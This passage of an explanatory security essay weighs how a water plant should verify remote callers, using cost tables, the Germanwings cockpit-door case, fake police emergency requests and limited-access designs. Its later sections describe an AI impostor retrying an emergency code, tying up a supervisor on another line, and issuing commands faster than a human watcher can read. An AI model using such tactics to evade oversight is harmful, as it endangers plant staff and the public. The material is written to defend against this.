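If a caller says the matter can't wait and is telling the truth, a delay does more harm than usual. But if impostors say this more often than genuine callers do, the supervisor also has more reason to suspect fraud.

Suppose that 80% of impostors and 20% of genuine callers say it. The claim then raises the odds that the caller is hostile from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 250. Suppose also that every genuine caller who says it is right, and that the fault costs twice as much as usual, both per minute and after a refusal:

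| Choice | Ordinary request | Urgent request |
|---|---|---|
| Admit at once | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Refuse outright | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Call back | $2,050 | $4,500 |

The callback now does more harm than before, but skipping it has become worse by a much larger amount. In general, a claim of urgency favours skipping the callback only if it raises the harm of keeping a genuine caller waiting by a larger factor than it raises the odds of fraud. Here it doubles the harm and quadruples the odds.

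A threat to life can multiply the cost of delay by more than a thousand, which is why immediate admission was best when the supervisor could see the trapped worker. But an impostor can choose what to claim. Suppose one genuine request in 1,000 concerns a life in danger, and attackers learn that the plant opens a session at once for anyone who reports one. Every impostor will then make that claim, and about half of the calls reporting a life in danger will be hostile. That is far above the one in ten at which immediate admission stops being the best choice. Calling back would then have an expected cost of about $1.25 million, compared with $10 million for admitting every such caller at once.

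#### Real emergencies look the same

The 80% and 20% are invented, and the real rates are hard to find. Bhatti and colleagues list urgency among the long-standing tactics of telephone scams. Lyu and colleagues cite an analysis that found fear-inducing content in more than 60% of phishing emails. Both findings cover only impostors. A plant would also need to know how often its own engineers say a repair can't wait, which it could learn from its call records.

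Real engineers with a failing pump will make the same urgent requests as an impersonator. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) argues that the usual principles of persuasion may not separate honest messages from dishonest ones, since anybody who wants to influence people uses them. Readers also disagree about whether urgency is a warning sign. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing emails written by AI for particular recipients, 52.4% of the comments that treated urgency as a good or bad sign were positive and 47.6% were negative. Some participants thought a deadline made an email realistic, while others found it suspicious.

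At a plant at night, a claim of urgency is usually weak evidence of fraud, because hardly anyone calls at three in the morning about something that can wait. If 90% of genuine callers and 95% of impostors claim urgency, the claim barely helps a supervisor tell them apart. A supervisor who treated it as a sign of fraud would obstruct the people who most need to get in.

A request to skip the callback is probably better evidence. Engineers who know the procedure have little to gain from arguing about it, because the callback is their quickest way in. If 2% of them object and 50% of impostors do, an objection multiplies the odds that the caller is an impostor by 25. These rates are also invented, and a frightened engineer may object, so the right response is still to call back.

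Urgency can also do harm by distracting people, even if it doesn't persuade them. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* describes research in which people reading phishing emails focused on the urgent parts and tended to overlook the source, although other studies found no such effect. A supervisor preoccupied with an overheating pump may forget to ask who is on the phone.

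#### Checks prepared in advance

Checking a request conflicts with urgency only because the check takes time, and a plant can prepare in advance to make it faster. Some of the callback's four minutes may be spent finding the number, and some waiting for an engineer to wake up and find the phone. If the number is on the supervisor's desk and the on-call engineer keeps the phone within reach, the callback might take one minute. The expected loss with a callback then falls from $2,050 to about $850 per request. Over 1,000 requests, that saves about $1.2 million, which would pay for a good deal of preparation. A hardware key can shorten the wait to the few seconds it takes to log in.

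The plant can also give the supervisor an independent way to check the emergency, such as a temperature sensor on the pump or a camera in the chamber. These can show whether waiting would do serious harm, but not who is calling. An impostor who has been watching the plant could wait for a real fault and then call about it, so a genuine alarm does not replace the callback.

Making the fault less urgent may help even more. If a technician on site can switch to a spare pump, the fault might cost $50 a minute instead of $400. The ordinary four-minute callback would then have an expected loss of about $650, less than that of the one-minute callback when the fault costs $400 a minute. Emergency procedures still have to cover nights when there is no spare pump and the engineer doesn't answer.

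## Silence, emergencies and limits on what an admitted party can do

An engineer who doesn't answer a callback has failed a check, so the supervisor keeps the session closed. The plant also needs a rule that works without the supervisor, who may be asleep, ill, on another call or out inspecting a tank when a request arrives.

### Staying shut or opening

When the gatekeeper does not respond, the lock or system follows its default on silence, which is either to keep the door shut until somebody decides or to open it after a set time. Keeping it shut stops an impostor who calls while nobody is at the desk, but it also stops a colleague who has come because the supervisor has collapsed.

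On the plant's invented figures, keeping the door shut costs less on average than opening it when the supervisor doesn't answer. If genuine and hostile requests go unanswered equally often, opening costs an average of $20,000, the same as admitting any unchecked caller, while staying shut costs about $5,000. Attackers can also choose a time when the supervisor is unlikely to answer, or keep the supervisor busy on another line. If 5% of genuine requests and 50% of hostile ones go unanswered, the odds that an unanswered request is hostile rise from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 100, and the expected cost of opening rises to about $200,000.

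Opening the door becomes the better choice when keeping it closed does enough harm. At $400 a minute, and with the odds still at 1 to 999, refusal would have to prolong the fault by about 50 minutes. A plant can usually avoid that choice because, unlike an aircraft in flight, it has another gatekeeper to call, such as a duty manager at home. It can pass an unanswered request to that person and refuse only if they don't answer either.

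### When the power fails

A power cut can also leave a lock without instructions. Installers call a lock fail-safe if it opens when the power fails and fail-secure if it stays locked. An electromagnet that holds a door shut is fail-safe because it releases the door when the current stops, while a bolt that needs current to retract is fail-secure.

A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power. This protects people who need to get through the door but not whatever is behind it, since an intruder who can cut the power can walk in. The lock therefore needs a backup battery and an alarm. A fail-secure lock stays locked when it loses power, so it can keep firefighters out unless they have a key.

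Buildings normally let people leave freely even when the entrance is locked. A mechanical handle on the inside can open a fail-secure door without any power. This matters in a fire, when people may have seconds to leave and the power may fail. Letting them out doesn't give anyone control of the facility. However, a free exit can also help a thief leave or someone inside let in an accomplice, so facilities often put an alarm on an emergency exit instead of a lock.

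A remote session needs a similar rule for when the server that checks identities stops working. The session should normally stay closed, but closing it must not stop the pumps. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from six other countries, advises operators to consider whether the failure of a business system could shut down an industrial process, and whether staff have a tested way to carry on by hand. If a plant can't run without its remote connection, its operators will be under pressure to reopen the connection before anyone knows who is at the other end.

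### The cockpit door

On airliners, the cockpit door unlocks if the pilots do not respond to a request to enter, after a delay that gives them time to object. The BEA's *Final Report* (2016), by the French air accident investigators, describes the cockpit door of an Airbus A320 operated by the German airline Germanwings. Its outer sheets are bullet-proof, and three electrical catches lock it as soon as it closes. Crew in the cabin have a keypad. The pilots have cameras that show them who is outside and a switch with "unlock" and "lock" positions that springs back to normal.

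| Code entered on the keypad | What the pilots do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | A buzzer sounds for one second and the door stays locked |
| Emergency | Nothing | A signal sounds for 15 seconds, then the door unlocks for 5 seconds |
| Either | Hold the switch at "unlock" | The door unlocks immediately |
| Either | Move the switch to "lock" | The door stays locked and the keypad stops working for 5 minutes |

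These were the settings on this aircraft, but each airline can choose its own. The pilots can cancel a lockout at any time, or start another five minutes by moving the switch to "lock" again. If the system loses power, the door unlocks but stays closed. A pilot in the cockpit can open it with a mechanical handle or, if the door jams, get out through an escape hatch that works only from inside.

The emergency code lets someone into the cockpit after 15 seconds unless a pilot locks the door. A flight attendant can therefore get in if both pilots are unconscious. If a hijacker has forced the code out of the crew, a conscious pilot can see the camera picture and lock the door within those 15 seconds.

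#### Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise. About half a minute later the co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The captain had been gone for just over four minutes when the access buzzer sounded. Calls on the cabin intercom followed, then knocking, then violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps 6 minutes and 35 seconds after the buzzer, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

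The recorder picked up a single one-second buzzer, the signal for an ordinary request. After such a request the door stays locked unless a pilot opens it, so the co-pilot could keep the crew out by not responding. The co-pilot could also have blocked the emergency code by moving the switch to "lock". One lockout would have ended before the crash, but the co-pilot could have started another.

The door worked as its designers intended. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators wanted cockpit doors that intruders could not force, and they assumed that the threat would come from the cabin. The BEA wrote that a door "cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." Regulators had provided for an incapacitated pilot, but had not fully considered one who deliberately refused to respond.

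#### Changes considered afterwards

Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant would come in whenever a pilot left. The attendant could open the door, and the BEA thought another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's thinking.

The BEA also saw limits to this rule. Pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them, and the extra person in the cockpit might be a danger. On the second concern, the European agency replied that many airlines already followed the practice and that it knew of no incident caused by cabin crew on the flight deck. A German task force also supported the rule, but pilot and cabin crew unions suggested that airlines could abolish it.

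Other proposals would have let someone outside the cockpit overrule the pilot inside, using either a fingerprint reader that recognised the flight crew or a key taken by a pilot who left. The BEA also considered moving the door behind the toilet so that pilots would not have to enter the cabin, but passengers would then lose that toilet. It judged that such designs either weakened security or added cost with little security benefit. It considered hijacking a greater threat than a repeat of flight 9525 and recommended no change to the doors.

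An earlier case in the BEA's report supports that caution. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight to Las Vegas became incoherent and left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help. The flight's own captain then tried to get back in with the door code, and passengers held him down. A fingerprint reader that nobody inside could block would have correctly identified him as an authorised operator and let him in, even though he was no longer fit to fly.

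A person who gets back in may also be too late. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain returned to the cockpit after the relief co-pilot had put the aircraft into a descent. The captain tried to pull the aircraft up, but the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and 217 people died.

#### If an AI system held the code

An AI system without a body can't press the keys on a cockpit door. But if the water plant copied the door's design for remote sessions, so that anyone who entered the emergency code got in unless the supervisor objected within 15 seconds, the design would lose several of its protections.

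Few people can reach a cockpit keypad, and the passengers among them have gone through airport security. Anyone on the internet might reach the plant's login page, and the code would not show who was asking. An AI impostor could also try repeatedly. If the supervisor misses the signal 5% of the time and otherwise locks the system for five minutes, the impostor can make about 96 attempts in an eight-hour shift. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is above 99%. A real supervisor would become suspicious long before that, but the plant shouldn't depend on it and should cancel the code after one refusal.

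The five-second opening is also less of a limit for software. A flight attendant has to push the door before it locks again, but a program can connect in a fraction of a second and stay connected after the login page closes, so the plant would have to limit the session itself.

An AI impostor could also prevent the supervisor from responding by keeping them talking on one line while it enters the code on another. Remote access should therefore be refused if the supervisor does not respond. A door that opens after a set time without a response makes more sense for a control room inside the fence, where a colleague who has already passed the gate may need to reach a supervisor who has collapsed.

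### Emergency exceptions

The cockpit code is an emergency exception, a procedure that skips some of the usual checks when waiting could cost lives. Emergency data requests to technology companies are another. Police normally need a warrant or other legal order to get a customer's data, but they can send these requests without a warrant in a life-or-death situation. According to Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022), the United States has about 18,000 police organisations, so a company can't easily tell whether a request is genuine.

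Criminals exploit this by sending requests from hijacked police and government email accounts. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that the FBI had urged police departments and governments around the world to secure their email systems. The FBI's alert, *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), describes a market in stolen accounts. One seller offered government email addresses, guidance on making the requests, and real stolen subpoenas to copy. Another charged $100 to teach the method. In fake requests from December 2023, criminals claimed that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered at once.

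A genuine address is therefore poor evidence that a police officer wrote the message, and convincing paperwork is not much better. In March 2024 a criminal posted pictures of a fraudulent request to PayPal about a supposed child-trafficking investigation. The request included a case number and a legal code, but PayPal refused it.

The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the authority the request claims to come from. A reply to the sender may go to someone who has hijacked the account, so only a call to the authority, on a number the company looks up itself, uses a separate channel.

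#### How often the exception is used

The alert reports a rise in both forum posts on the subject and fraudulent requests, but gives no figures for total requests or fakes. A company therefore can't use it to estimate the prior odds that a request is fake. It would have to keep its own record of how many emergency requests it receives and how many the supposed senders later disown.

The number of emergency requests matters as well as the share that are fake. If a company gets two a week, someone can telephone the authority about each one and review it properly the next day. If it gets 200, reviewers will probably sample or skim them, and the emergency exception will have become an ordinary procedure with fewer checks.

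#### Review afterwards

Later review deters people who expect to answer for what they did. A police officer who invents an emergency to avoid getting a warrant can be questioned about the case file and may lose their career. An engineer who uses an emergency login because the ordinary one is slow can expect a conversation with a manager. Review doesn't deter an impostor with a hijacked account, who won't have to answer for the access and will already have the data when the review takes place.

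The plant needs a warning while the emergency exception is in use, in case the user is an impostor. Industrial operators often keep a "break-glass" account that bypasses normal security controls in a safety incident. The NCSC says that staff should never use it for routine access, and that any attempt to use it must set off the most serious alarm in the security operations centre. An alarm on attempts can alert staff while an impostor is still guessing the password. A small utility without such a centre could send the alarm to two managers' phones.

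The next day, somebody who did not use the account should compare the reported emergency with the plant's own readings, review the commands, and change the password. If the emergency was real but the ordinary checks were too slow, the plant should make them faster. Otherwise staff will keep using the exception and get so used to the alarm that they stop reacting to it.

### Admitting someone with limits

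So far the requester has either got in or stayed out. Limited admission is entry restricted in area, powers or time, and open to withdrawal. Most of the restrictions work for both doors and sessions:

| Restriction | At the gate | In a remote session |
|---|---|---|
| A place to wait | A vestibule with two interlocked doors | An intermediary computer outside the control network |
| Supervision | An escort | A member of staff who follows each command |
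| Area | One building | One pump |
| Powers | Looking without touching | Viewing without issuing commands |
| Time | A pass that expires at 23:00 | A connection that exists only during the job |
| Withdrawal | The escort takes the visitor out | A cut-off on the plant's side |

In an entry vestibule, the inner door can't open until the outer one has closed. The visitor waits between them while the guard checks the badge and makes a call, and anyone who slips in behind the visitor is in the vestibule too. The guard can refuse someone here without having to remove them from the plant. The outer door should open from inside so that people in the vestibule can get out in a fire.

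The NCSC recommends a similar arrangement for remote sessions, which it calls a brokered connection. The outside party connects to an intermediary in a separate part of the network, and the intermediary passes on only permitted traffic, so the control system is never directly exposed to the internet. The NCSC also recommends that every connection start from inside the control network, so that the network doesn't have to accept connections from outside. This resembles the supervisor's callback, in which the plant chooses whom to contact.

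If the session allows it, a technician at the plant can act as the escort and enter the commands while the engineer explains each step by phone. An impostor then has to persuade a person who can see the pump, and can't act faster than that person types. Repairs take longer this way, and the technician has to know enough to recognise a dangerous instruction.

Software or hardware can enforce view-only access. A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. If it carries the pump's readings out of the plant, nobody can send a command back through it, even with an administrator's password. A software setting is cheaper, but a mistake or an intruder can change it.

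The plant can also switch a connection on for one job and off afterwards, which the NCSC calls just-in-time access. A stolen password is then useless unless the connection is open. The connection should close automatically, because a supervisor at the end of a night shift may forget to close it.

#### Official guidance on remote access and AI

The NCSC's guidance, which the Australian partner agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), dates to 15 January, describes its principles as goals, not minimum requirements. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026), a notice to the water industry, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) emphasises that operators should trust nobody implicitly and keep re-checking access against identity, context and risk. Under this approach, a requester who passed the callback at 22:00 would not automatically keep the same access at 23:00.

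CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), produced by nine agencies from seven countries, covers AI systems that an operator chooses to install. It doesn't address unknown AI callers, but its limits would suit an agent that the utility had issued to its engineer. It recommends sending data out to the AI system so that the system has no standing route into the plant. In one example, an AI that predicts equipment failures has read-only access. The guidance also recommends that logs record an AI's identity separately from those of people and ordinary machines. It advises limiting an AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and says large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

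All of this is voluntary, and many water utilities have weaker security than the guidance assumes. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that by October 2026 that summer's attacks had reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet, and some had default passwords or none. The industry group it covers wants binding rules for equipment that federal agencies own, which would still leave out most town water plants. Before setting any limits on the official session, utilities have to take exposed controllers offline, which CISA has urged them to do as soon as possible, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*.

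### How limits change the proof required

The supervisor needs less evidence when an impostor could do less harm, because the likelihood ratio required falls in proportion to the cost of a false admission. Changing the chlorine dose required a ratio of about 400 when a false admission cost $2 billion. If the controller rejects doses outside a safe range, and this reduces the cost to $100 million, the required ratio falls to about 20. A passed callback, with its ratio of 95, is then enough, and the plant no longer has to ask for a hardware key and a second approver.

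Limits can also let the supervisor offer something better than a refusal. After a failed callback, the odds that the caller is hostile are about 1 to 50. Suppose a view-only session would expose the plant to a $50,000 loss if the caller were an impostor, but would let a genuine engineer talk on-site staff through part of the repair, which halves the cost of keeping the engineer out.

| Choice after a failed callback | Loss from impostors | Loss from delaying genuine engineers | Total |
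|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the pump | $389,000 | $0 | $389,000 |
| Refusal | $0 | $4,900 | $4,900 |
| View-only session | $970 | $2,450 | $3,420 |

The view-only session is the cheapest choice as long as the caller can't turn it into full control. A 1% chance of that happening would raise the average loss from an impostor from $50,000 to about $250,000, making refusal cheaper. With these figures, view-only access remains the cheapest choice only if the restriction fails in no more than about 1 case in 260. A data diode might meet that standard, but a menu setting on an old server probably wouldn't. The NCSC advises against using obsolete products to enforce security.

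This calculation has another weakness. The $50,000 has to include whatever the impostor might do later with what it has seen.

### Where limits fail

#### Secrets

A supervisor can end a session but can't take back what the other party has already seen, so view-only access is a weak restriction when the information itself is valuable. CISA lists network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety documents among the data that stay valuable to attackers for a long time. An impostor who copies the plant's diagrams can use them a year later to plan an attack or to impersonate an engineer more convincingly.

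One criminal quoted in the FBI's alert claimed that hijacked government accounts could be used to steal data through emergency requests, and that the data could then support phishing or malware attacks on government. Admitting an impostor at one organisation can therefore make it more likely that another organisation will admit one.

The best protection is to show an admitted party only what its task requires. An engineer diagnosing pump 3 needs its temperature, pressure and recent alarms, but probably not a map of the network. The plant can send out those readings and keep its other data inside.

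CISA warns that if an operator trains an AI model on plant readings, the model may retain them in some form. Readings that seem harmless because they soon go out of date can therefore last longer than expected. Before a plant lets an outside agent read its data, it should settle whether the agent's supplier may keep the data or train on it.

#### Damage done in seconds

Cutting off a session prevents further commands but can't undo one already carried out. For example, if a command closes a valve too quickly, the moving water behind it can cause a pressure surge that bursts a pipe, and a supervisor who disconnects the session ten seconds later can only limit the damage.

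The equipment has to prevent this kind of harm. A valve can have a motor that is too slow to cause a surge, or a pipe can have a relief valve that no remote command can disable. The controller can reject settings outside a safe range, as with the chlorine dose. These limits work equally well against a hostile agent and an engineer who mistakenly types an extra zero. They will sometimes block an unusual but necessary repair, and somebody should then have to change the limit at the machine.

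#### An agent faster than its watcher

A person escorting a visitor can usually keep up with what the visitor does. If an AI agent sends ten commands a second and its supervisor needs five seconds to read each one, then after a minute the agent has sent 600 and the supervisor has read 12. CISA advises caution with AI systems that directly influence control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. According to AMPYX CYBER's *AI Attacks on OT*, CISA also says that agentic attack frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. The familiar restrictions are therefore still the right ones, but those that depend on a person noticing something become much weaker.

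The plant can slow the agent down by accepting one command at a time and holding each until the supervisor approves it. This suits restarting a pump, where a ten-second delay hardly matters, though a supervisor who has to approve many commands may stop reading them. It can't work for a process that needs adjusting every second, so automatic controls on site should handle such a process, and the remote party should not have access to it.

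Software can also monitor commands as fast as the agent sends them. Industrial equipment usually repeats the same few commands, so unusual ones stand out, and an intrusion prevention system can block them without waiting for a person. But emergency repairs can also involve unusual commands, so the system may cut off a genuine engineer halfway through one. An intruder can also avoid detection by sending ordinary commands at a harmful moment, such as stopping a pump just as a tank is about to overflow.

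A session can also be set to close when the supervisor goes silent. If the supervisor must confirm every ten minutes that they are still watching, an agent can't carry on for hours after the supervisor has fallen asleep. It can still do a lot in ten minutes, so the other limits remain necessary.

### When the wrong party is already inside

The co-pilot of flight 9525 could keep everyone else out of the cockpit because the pilot inside controls the door lock. The attackers who reached water utilities' controllers in July 2026 similarly shut the staff out by changing addresses and passwords. An admitted party should never control the means of removing it, so the plant's cut-off has to be on equipment that the remote session can't reach. The supervisor should be able to use the cut-off without anyone else's permission.

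How much the supervisor has to cut off depends on how the plant built its network. The plant can withdraw one supplier's access and leave the others working if each outside party has a separate, temporary connection, but it may have to disconnect the whole site if everything shares one network. The NCSC suggests that a site with data diodes may be able to keep sending out readings while isolated, so that staff elsewhere can still see what is happening. It wants operators to test their isolation plans regularly, and to check whether their contracts allow a supplier to send someone in person when remote support stops.

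A controller that has accepted a wrong chlorine dose may go on applying it after the intruder is disconnected. Staff then need to restore the correct settings from a copy the intruder could not have changed, and they should check the on-screen readings against a gauge or a water sample before trusting them.

Staff also need a way to regain control if the intruder has locked them out of the software. The BEA's objection to cockpit overrides applies, since any route that lets staff back in could also let an attacker in. The problem is easier to solve at a water plant than on an aircraft, because the route can be a manual control beside the pump, with no network connection.
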